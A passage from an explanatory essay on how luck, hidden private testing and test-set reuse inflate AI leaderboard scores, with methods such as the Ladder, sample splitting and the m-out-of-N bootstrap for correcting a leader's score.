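| 0 (identical copies) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 40 | 81 | 2 | 79 |

When the variants differ more, a provider gains more from private testing, and a smaller share of that gain is luck. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, fresh votes would remove only 4 of the 42 points gained. Nobody outside the companies and Arena can tell which row is closest to the truth, because Arena gives the private scores only to the provider.

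As with a lucky seed, the remaining 38 points are a real advantage for anyone who uses the chosen variant. This holds only if the released model is the one that earned the score, which was not the case with the customized Llama 4 entry. But another team that uses the same training method once should expect an average variant, which would score 38 points lower. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one through this kind of selection.

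I think the score is correct, as Arena says, but misleads anyone who uses it to compare methods, as its critics say. More votes can't fix this, because they only make the chosen variant's score more precise. To compare methods fairly, readers need to know how many variants there were, and preferably how each one scored.

How quickly the luck disappears depends on whether Arena counts votes from the private test in the public score. Hays and colleagues note that if the public score uses only votes collected after release, the provider gains nothing from luck in private testing. If Arena pools the old votes with the new, the luck fades gradually as new votes come in. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 test votes would still be about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes, and 1 point after 30,000.

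### What Arena's rules now require

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy page last updated in April 2026, describes the current procedure. A provider may test several variants of an unreleased model, each under its own anonymous label. Each test runs until the score is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the provider withdraws the variant. Arena then shares the result privately with the provider and removes the variant from the site. If the provider later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model collects "enough fresh votes".

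Singh and colleagues had made five demands. The policy fully meets one of them.

| Demand | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private variants | Only the provider sees private results; tests of public models must run to the end and their scores appear | Only for public models |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; capacity is the only constraint | No |
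| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded, or both worse and more expensive than others; no equal shares | No |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones | Partly |
| List all retired models | A public list | Yes |

Arena itself proposed the preliminary mark. In its 2025 reply, it promised the mark only where a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The current rule is stricter in that it applies to any model a provider tested before release, but it no longer sets a number of votes. It also doesn't specify whether the old votes still count.

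Another rule would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, at least for models listed on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, limits the leaderboard to models available worldwide from their original developers. Its rules on private testing are essentially the same.

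Publishing all the private scores would help most with comparing methods, but companies have an understandable reason to resist, since the scores could reveal unreleased products. Hays and colleagues propose a remedy for luck that doesn't require publishing those scores. They were concerned with providers that publicly enter several copies of one model, which gives it several chances at a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, adding one copy moved some models up seven places or more.

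Under their proposal, each provider ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one the provider ranked above it. For example, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069. If Cohere had ranked the lower-scoring copy first, the other copy's score would also have counted as 1052. If it had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, its best score would have been 1069, but it could not have known in advance which copy that would be. On average, it would gain almost nothing by entering both. The proposal does not remove, and is not meant to remove, the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ.

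### What to ask a submitter

Someone who presents a leaderboard result as evidence for a training method should be able to answer these questions:

- How many variants did you train, and how many did you score on this test or a similar one, including private tests and tests you stopped early?
- What differed between them? If it was only the seed, the spread of their scores shows how much the method's results vary by chance. If the data or the settings also differed, part of the gain comes from tuning.
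- How did you choose the one you published, and does its score include any results that you used to choose it?
- What did the other variants score? If a full list is too sensitive, the mean and standard deviation would be enough for a rough comparison.
- Is the published model the same as the one you tested?
- How many attempts did the competing method get?

Arena can check how many times a team tried a test on its platform. When a team runs a test on its own computers, only the team knows how many times it tried.

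If the submitter won't answer, a reader can calculate how few hidden attempts could explain the lead. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of two is on average 11 points better than a single attempt, the best of three 17 points better, and the best of ten 31. With leading models about 3 points apart, one extra attempt could move a model up three or four places. A 10-point lead over a rival method is therefore weak evidence that the method is better, unless we know that both sides made the same number of attempts.

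## Check how often the same test set was used

Counting attempts, both published and hidden, measures the effect of luck only if the attempts don't depend on earlier test results. On a leaderboard they usually do. A team submits a model, keeps the latest change if the score rose, and builds the next model on top of it. Other teams read about the change and copy it. Some changes help only because they happen to suit the items in that test set, and later models keep them. This inflates scores even if nobody cheats or sees the test items, because every score gives a little information about the answers. Researchers call this inflation adaptive overfitting.

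Luck raises the best score among *k* independent attempts on the same *n* test items by an amount of order √(log *k* / *n*). When attempts build on earlier scores, the inflation can grow much faster with *k*, up to the order of √(*k* / *n*).

### How random guesses climb a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a contest asks 4,000 yes-or-no questions and reports the share that each submission answers correctly. The attacker does the following:

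1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The kept lists average about 50.6%. One such list barely beats guessing, but a majority vote among hundreds of them is much more accurate. Each list's advantage over guessing is proportional to 1/√*n*, and the vote multiplies it by roughly the square root of the number of lists, *k*, so the vote's advantage is roughly proportional to √(*k* / *n*).

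| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists | Accuracy of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Four times as many submissions roughly double the vote's gain, while the best single list barely improves. Only the final submission uses any feedback.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because the attack works even when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of public labels. Here that is 1.6 points, and Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places.

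A team that tries many small changes, keeps those that raise the score and combines them is following much the same procedure, even though it isn't submitting random answers.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm that publishes less. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a step size η. There is no best score yet.
2. Calculate the error rate of each new submission on the test set.
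3. If it is lower than the announced best by more than η, announce it as the new best, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

A team whose submission fails the third step learns only that it failed. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the announced best can improve only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. This limits how many different sequences of feedback the participants could see, and therefore how many different models the feedback could lead them to. Adding up the chance of a misleading score over all those models gives:

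P(announced best is off by more than ε + η) ≤ exp( −2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) log(4*k*/η) + 1 )

A smaller η makes the announcements more precise but allows more of them, which leaks more information. The best compromise is an η of about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and the error is then of the same order:

error of the announced best = O( (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) )

The O means that the formula omits a constant factor. If that factor were 1, the bound for 4,000 items would be 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 18 points after a million. The bound hardly grows with the number of submissions, but it is far too loose to serve as an error bar because it has to hold against deliberate attackers. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to about *n*^(−0.4) by adding random noise. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), because errors of that size arise even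 when nobody uses earlier scores to choose later submissions.

Guarantees can be tighter when the feedback is simpler. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a version in which the developer learns only whether a model beat the previous best. With 5,000 items and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the first model announced as a new best has a score within 2.4 points of its true value, and the seventh has a score within 4.7 points. The bounds for all seven models hold together with 95% confidence.

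Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own threshold, accepting a new best score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. Any such threshold also hides small improvements that are real.

### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

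The two main studies of test set reuse in practice date from 2019, before language models dominated the field. Both found much less damage than the theory allows.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while scores on the private part determine the winner at the end. Contestants therefore reuse only the public part, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much this heavy reuse inflated the public score.

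In the 34 competitions that measured plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a split that was not properly random, three had a public or private part of only about 90 to 210 items, and one had a test set based on recordings from seven people.

The busiest competition received 35,247 submissions on a public test set of 249,344 items. Its public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top 10% of submissions, although the random-guess attack with that many submissions could have added about 8 points on yes-or-no questions. In two of the other large competitions, the public and private scores of the top 10% differed by about one point, in opposite directions.

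Finer tests did find some signs of adaptation. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions and least among teams' first submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this, while SWE-bench Verified has 500. Kaggle also has two safeguards that academic benchmarks often lack. It limits how often teams can submit, and its contestants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have reason to distrust small public gains.

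In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. Both image-recognition benchmarks had been heavily used for almost a decade. The researchers drew pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran existing models on the new test sets.

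| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Line through the results | new = 1.69 × old − 72.7 | new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 |
| Accuracy of the old leader | 98.4% → 95.5% | 82.9% → 72.2% |
| Its rank on the new test | 1st | 3rd |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If reuse had caused the falls in accuracy, that gain would have been less than one point, because the newest models came after the most tuning on the old images and should have lost the most.

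Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photos, which differed in how readily human annotators had matched the chosen photos to their categories. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below accuracy on the original test to 2 points above it. This design can't rule out that reuse caused a drop of about the same number of points for every model, but a uniform drop would not change the ranking.

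### Why the order can hold when the scores don't

Harder images lower every model's score but can leave the order unchanged. Suppose each model has a skill level, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Recht and colleagues describe a bell-curve version of this idea. Making the images half a unit harder on its scale lowers a score of 90% to 78% and a score of 80% to 63%. The original scores are too high as predictions for the harder images, but the order is the same and the gap has grown from 10 points to 15, much like the pattern on CIFAR-10.

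Similarity between models also limits overfitting to a reused test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than you would expect from their accuracies alone. Like near-copies on a leaderboard, a thousand similar models therefore give far fewer than a thousand separate chances to overfit.

The third reason is that inflation does little harm to a ranking if every model's score is inflated by about the same amount. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings for one model design, then compared the test score of the setting that did best on the test set with that of the setting that did best on validation data.

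Choosing on the test set added only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where both rules picked the same setting in almost half the runs. It added 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The eight designs ranked in the same order under both rules on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single neighbouring pair swapped places.

These results cover single random searches, not searches where people study each result before choosing the next setting, or the accumulated effect of many teams over several years. They also apply only when every team tunes the same way. If method A's teams tuned on the test set and method B's teams used validation data, inflation like that on MRPC would exceed the 0.9-point lead of A's best entry over B's in the made-up leaderboard.

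### Near-ties at the top

Much of the agreement between old and new rankings comes from models whose accuracies are far apart. The models in the ImageNet replication ranged from 21% to 83% on the original test set, and no plausible amount of test-set reuse would put the worst above the best. But leaderboard readers usually care about the first few rows, where the gaps are often below one percentage point.

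Those rows did change order in the replication. The fourth-ranked ImageNet model, at 82.5%, came first on the new images, and the old leader came third. Both scored 72.2% after rounding, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The MRPC designs that changed places in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment were 0.3 points apart, while repeated runs of the same design varied by about 1.3 points.

Roelofs and colleagues point out that near-ties can also change order without any overfitting, because two finite test sets never give exactly the same scores. They therefore compared scores rather than counting changes in rank. In the photo-quality contest, Blum and Hardt checked the public top ten against the private data. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth entries differed significantly from the first. Even if a benchmark's rankings have a good record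 of replicating, that record is poor support for a half-point lead, and a similar lead on new items would be better evidence.

### Does this hold for language models?

Moritz Hardt, Blum's co-author, calls model rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks in a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay introducing his book on benchmarks. His evidence includes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

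Hardt doesn't extend this reassurance to language models. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so some models have seen far more material resembling the test than others. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam, and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

Scores on new test problems can drop more for some models than for others, which distorts rankings more than a uniform drop would. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school math problems, with scores on a newly written equivalent. Some models lost up to 8 points, and several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's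 text also tended to lose more, which suggests that the cause was test problems in the training data rather than feedback from scores.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions of six benchmarks lowered scores but largely preserved the ranking of the models. This is a weaker test than new questions would be, because reworded questions still have the same answers.

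The Ladder works because new records are rare when there is only one ranking. If a benchmark has ten tasks and users weight them differently, many more submissions can be the best at something, and each one reveals information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, for a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is proportional to that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

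They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks or categories each. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two models answered each question, and the final submission combined the successful rules by majority vote. They made 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, depending on the benchmark.

| Feedback to the attacker | Falsely ranked first, average | Range across benchmarks |
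|---|---|---|
| Only new records in the overall score | 48.5% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Task scores of any submission that no earlier one matched or beat on every task | 95.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

"Falsely ranked first" means the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. It did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. Allouah and Duchi note that developers have a commercial reason to game language-model rankings. They leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

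Bertran and colleagues tested a setting closer to ordinary development. They had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improve models on eight machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on held-out data for all eight tasks. Agents that were told only whether they had beaten their previous best did as well as those that saw exact scores.

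Their explanation is that successful training recipes can be described in a few words. There are only so many recipes that short, so even a long search has few ways to fit the quirks of particular items. To test this, they summarized each improved recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it.

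The result was different when the researchers let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 recorded models, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. New agents working from summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores, and failed on 6 of the other 64. Someone who doubts a leaderboard result could run a similar check by giving a short description of the training method to a team that has never seen the test scores.

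## Correct the leader's score for luck

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be higher than the entry's true score, even if the test set is new and every team submitted only once, because ranking by measured score favours entries that had good luck on the test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions of oil leases, where the winner was often the bidder who had overestimated the oil by the most.

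The leader's score can be too high on average even when each entry's score is unbiased. If two entries are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the higher score, which is the one people quote, is on average 1.1 points too high.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that the size of the error depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. Suppose the leader has a measured score of 77 and a true score of 73, while the best entry has a true score of 75. The leader's measured score is 4 points too high as an estimate of its own true score, but only 2 points too high as an estimate of the best true score in the table. The 2-point difference between these errors is the regret, which is what a user loses by picking the leader instead of the best entry. The 4-point error matters to someone deciding whether to use the leading model,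 while the 2-point error matters to a researcher who wants to know how far the field has progressed.

### Shrink the score toward the method's average

The simplest correction needs only the scores and the size of the test. It moves the leader's score part of the way back to the average for its method:

best estimate = method's average + (real variance / total variance) × (score − method's average)

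In the made-up leaderboard, the scores of each method have a variance of 9, of which 4 is test luck and 5 is real differences between entries. So we should believe 5/9 of any entry's lead over its method's average. Method A's leader typically scores 77.5 and method B's 76.6:

- A: 70 + 5/9 × 7.5 = 74.2
- B: 72 + 5/9 × 4.6 = 74.6

The correction reverses the order. A's leader loses more because it was further above its method's average. If scores follow a bell curve, the leader needs no further adjustment for having come first, because entries from method A that score 77.5 have an average true score of 74.2 whether or not they lead the table.

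The reversal is far from certain, though. Each estimate still has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so there is only a 57% probability that B's leader is the better entry.

On a real leaderboard, we can calculate the total variance of a method's scores and subtract the variance due to test luck, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, to get the real variance. This works poorly for small groups, because a variance calculated from ten scores is typically off by almost half. The choice of group also matters. If we shrink both leaders toward the average of all 110 entries, A's gets 74.4 and B's gets 73.8, so A stays ahead. Shrinking each leader toward its own method's average makes sense here because B's entries really are better on average, which is evidence about B's leader too.

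### What shared test items change

The calculation also treats each entry's test luck as independent, but the entries share some of it because they all answer the same questions. This shared luck doesn't add to the spread between scores, so we shouldn't subtract it from that spread.

Suppose the standard error of the gap between two entries is 2 points, as Wang's results suggest, instead of 2.8. Then only 2 of the 4 units of test variance come from luck that differs between entries. If the scores in the table still have a variance of 9, real differences account for 7, and we should treat 7/9 of each lead as real. The corrected scores are 75.8 for A's leader and 75.6 for B's, so A is ahead again. The order reverses only if less than about 69% of the variance is real. To check whether it is, we need each entry's results on each item, which let us calculate the standard error of the gap directly.

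To measure how much such details matter, Møllersen and Holsbø varied their simulation of 1,000 classifiers on a 3,000-item test but kept the best true accuracy at 90%. For the correlated cases, they based the similarity between classifiers on ImageNet models.

| Classifiers | Expected top score |
|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 91.7% |
| Equally good, correlated | 91.4% |
| True accuracies spread from 87.5% to 90%, independent | 91.3% |
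| Spread and correlated | 91.0% |

Realistic assumptions therefore reduce the excess from 1.7 points to 1.0. Correlation also makes the top score less predictable, because luck shared by all the entries doesn't average out.

They then worked backwards from a 2024 Kaggle contest on predicting obesity risk, in which 3,498 teams competed on 13,840 test items and the winner scored 91.16%. They capped the observed scores at lower and lower values until they had a set of true accuracies that would produce this top score on average. The resulting cap was 90.62%, which estimates the best true accuracy in the contest, which is not necessarily the winner's. The correction is only about half a percentage point, but 1,134 teams, roughly a third of the field, scored above 90.62%.

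### Choose on one half, score on the other

Sample splitting needs no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the correlation between entries:

1. Divide the test items at random into two halves.
2. Rank the entries on one half.
3. Report the leader's score on the other half.

If the items are independent, luck on the items used for ranking doesn't carry over to the others, so the reported score is right on average. But the score is less precise because it comes from fewer items. For a score of 79%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points on 500 items to 2.6 points on 250. Ranking on half the items also makes it more likely that the wrong entry comes first.

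Repeating the split many times makes better use of the data. The leader's average drop from one half to the other estimates the winner's curse on a test of half the size. Among closely matched entries, the winner's curse is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so multiplying the drop by √(1/2), or about 0.71, estimates it for the full test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split SWE-bench Verified 200 times and found an average drop of 1.96 points for the leader. This implies that the leader's score on the full 500 problems is about 1.4 points too high.

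The split helps only if nobody used the items during development that were reserved for scoring. If teams have already tuned their models on the whole test set, splitting it afterward can't undo the overfitting.

Correction isn't always worthwhile. In simulations of experiments with two or more treatments, Berman and colleagues found that a form of sample splitting gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were about equally good, but the uncorrected score did best when one was much better than the others. A clear winner would have won regardless of luck, so its score needs little correction, and correcting it adds noise.

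### Resample fewer tasks

Xu and colleagues use a more elaborate method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates the drawing of a new test set by drawing tasks at random from the existing one. Their version draws *m* tasks from a test of *N*, where *m* is smaller than *N*:

1. Draw *m* tasks with replacement, so that the same task can appear more than once, and keep every model's result on each drawn task.
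2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the leader of this new ranking and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference is the excess.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the excesses, and multiply by √(*m*/*N*), because a smaller test has more luck in it.

As a formula:

adjustment = √(*m*/*N*) × average of (leader's score on the drawn tasks − same model's score on all *N* tasks)

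The same calculation works for second place, third place and so on. For a test of 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks 5,000 times. Because each drawn task includes every model's result on it, the method accounts for shared luck without having to estimate the correlations.

An ordinary bootstrap draws a full *N* tasks, and it fails when models are equally good. Suppose two such models differ by 2 points on the test only because of luck. The bootstrap treats the test scores as the truth, so it simulates contests in which one model really is 2 points better. That model wins most of them on ability, so the method underestimates how much luck raised the actual winner's score. More tasks don't solve the problem, because the lucky gap and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

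Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to the lucky gap, so luck decides most of the simulated contests, as it did the real one. For two equally good models with independent errors, an ordinary bootstrap recovers on average 71% of the true excess. Drawing 268 tasks out of 500 recovers 81%, and drawing 41 recovers 96%. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with two models half a point apart, drawing 268 tasks likewise reduced the error in the winner's score, from 1.23 points to 0.22.

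When one model is clearly better, small draws have the opposite problem of making a real gap look like luck. With two models 10 points apart, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points when it drew 268 tasks and 0.82 when it drew 41. No general rule gives the best *m*. Xu and colleagues set *m* to *N* to the power of 0.9 before looking at the results, and this gave the smallest adjustment of the six settings they tried on all 14 benchmarks.

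### The SWE-bench audit

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026, which had 173 entries. Two systems, both built on Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place with 79.2%. The method subtracts 0.9 points from each, for an adjusted score of 78.3%. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, but tied entries receive the average of the adjustments for the places they share. The third-place entry drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, which reduces its gap to the leaders from 0.4 points to about 0.1.

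The order is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated the range of ranks that covers at least the middle 80% of its results, then grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges all share a rank. The top group has 13 entries, or 29 when the ranges cover 99% of the results. These groups are descriptive, and formal confidence sets of possible winners are a stricter way to answer the same question.

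The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The 2026 leaders' scores were probably 0.9 points too high, and seven of the 2025 gains were smaller than that. Those seven gains may still be real, because the records they broke were also top scores and so probably too high, and part of the excess cancels when we subtract one score from the other. But a gain of half a point on this test is weak evidence of progress.

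Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The top group contained more than one model on 12 of the 14. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
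| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The adjustments are largest for the shortest tests. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 problems to reduce the expected excess in the top score to half a point.

The method assumes that tasks are independent, but problems from the same software project may not be. When the researchers let problems from the same project vary together on SWE-bench Verified, which covers 12 projects, the adjustment for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top group shrank from 13 entries to 4. The score correction is therefore more trustworthy than the grouping. On Tau2 Telecom, the same change raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though that benchmark's tasks fall into only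 three categories.

### Does the correction work?

In one of two tests of the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models and corrected their scores on one half, and compared the corrected scores with the same models' scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73 across the 14 benchmarks. The error grew on two of them, Tau2 Telecom and the combined LiveBench tasks, both of which have a clear leader.

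In the other test, they generated 100 artificial leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores, which also let them compare several corrections.

| Correction | Average error of the leader's score (points) | Typical size of the error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
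| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The last column is the root mean squared error, which counts errors in both directions. It stays above 1.5 points with every method because a correction removes only the average amount of luck, while the actual amount varies between leaderboards. Repeated splitting is nearly perfect on average, but its adjustments vary more than those of the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

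Shrinkage did badly here, probably because it used a single curve fitted to all 173 entries. Those entries range from weak to strong, so most of the spread between them is real, and the formula lowers the leader's score by only 0.3 points even though the best entries are close together. Shrinking toward the average of a narrower group, such as recent entries that use the same method, would have a larger effect.

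All these corrections adjust for luck in the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of results per entry, so their adjustment doesn't account for randomness in a model's answers. They also warn that test problems in the training data, repeated submissions and selective reporting can inflate scores further.

### Error bars for a winner

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't protect against the winner's curse, because it is centred on a score that is too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 equally good candidates on 500 items and put a standard 95% interval around the best score. The interval contained the true score only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true score.

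Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed the general theory in *Inference on Winners* (2024). Their conditional approach finds the true scores that are plausible given both the winner's measured score and the fact that it won. The resulting confidence interval is close to the ordinary one when the winner was far ahead, since winning is then little evidence of luck, but it can become extremely wide when the winner was barely ahead, since luck may have decided the ranking.

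A related test in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows why. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. The test accepts the strongest result only if its p-value is less than α times the next smallest, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With α at 0.1, a p-value of 0.001 passes if the runner-up's is 0.02 but fails if the runner-up's is 0.005, because the runner-up is then too close.

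Andrews and colleagues proposed a hybrid method to keep the intervals from becoming extremely wide. It first limits the winner's interval using intervals wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional approach. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the method relies on the errors following a bell curve with known or estimable correlations, and it never quite returns to the ordinary interval even when the winner is far ahead. Berman and colleagues found it stable in their simulations, but its intervals were wider than necessary. For leaderboards, I would use it to test whether the leader beats a fixed threshold, and the bootstrap to estimate roughly what the leader's score should have been.

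### Score the tuning procedure instead of its winner

The corrections so far apply to a particular entry. To compare training methods, we would rather know the average score a method would get on new data if someone ran it again and tuned it with the same budget. Zhang and colleagues aim to estimate this average. Their experiments tuned the instructions given to language models, not the models' weights, but the statistical problem is the same.

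Their method, called SIREN, starts when the tuning has finished:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the tuning produced.
2. Take test items that played no part in the tuning and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score the candidates on one half and give higher weights to those with higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the other half, using those weights.
5. Repeat for ten random splits and average the results. A bootstrap over the items gives a confidence interval.

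SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner makes the calculation unstable. When two candidates are nearly tied, a few items can change the pick, and the usual interval formulas don't account for this variation. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, but at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

Zhang and colleagues compared tuned with default instructions in 176 cases, covering 11 open models, mathematics and law questions, two tuning programs and four budgets. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2-7B scored 28.4% with default instructions. Its best tuned score after random search with a medium budget was 29.2%, so tuning seemed to help, but SIREN estimated the tuned score at 26.5%, which is below the default. Across all the cases, SIREN's estimate agreed with the researchers' reference value on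 whether tuning helped 167 times, compared with 109 times for the best score.

SIREN does change verdicts, but most of the disagreement arises because it estimates a different quantity, not because it corrects a winner's curse. The reference value assumes SIREN's own weighting, and at the setting used, the weights are almost equal. A candidate that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 30%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while most people would use the best candidate. When Zhang and colleagues judged each method against its own rule, the plain maximum did as well as SIREN. The average errors were 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively, and both methods gave the right verdict in 165 of the 176 cases. That check treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it probably understates the error of the plain maximum.

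A simulation in the same paper is better evidence that luck can decide a comparison. It compared two systems whose candidates were all equally good. One system had 3 candidates and the other had between 3 and 50, and each system's reported score was its best on the same 500 items.

| Candidates tried by system 1 | Candidates tried by system 2 | Excess in system 1's best score (points) | System 1 declared the winner |
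|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 50 | 3 | 4.0 | 94% |

SIREN's estimates for system 1 stayed within 0.3 points of the truth. The intervals always overlapped, so it never identified a winner. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a cautious rule that would also miss small real differences.

The most direct way to measure a tuning procedure is to run it again on different data. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model on the law questions, running the full tuning procedure 20 times and scoring each run on questions it had not used. The scores averaged 32.4%, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. One comparison can't show that the two always agree, and SIREN's guarantees cover only a finished search, not what another run might find.

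### Luck is only part of the lead

None of these corrections adjusts for unequal numbers of entries or unequal tuning. They estimate how good the chosen entry or procedure really is, and a training method with more entries has more chances to produce one that really is good.

Suppose the made-up leaderboard had so many test items that test luck disappeared. The best of A's 100 entries would have an expected score of 75.6, and the best of B's ten 75.4. A, the worse method, would still be slightly ahead on average, even though there would be no winner's curse left to correct. To remove this advantage, we have to compare the methods at equal numbers of entries.

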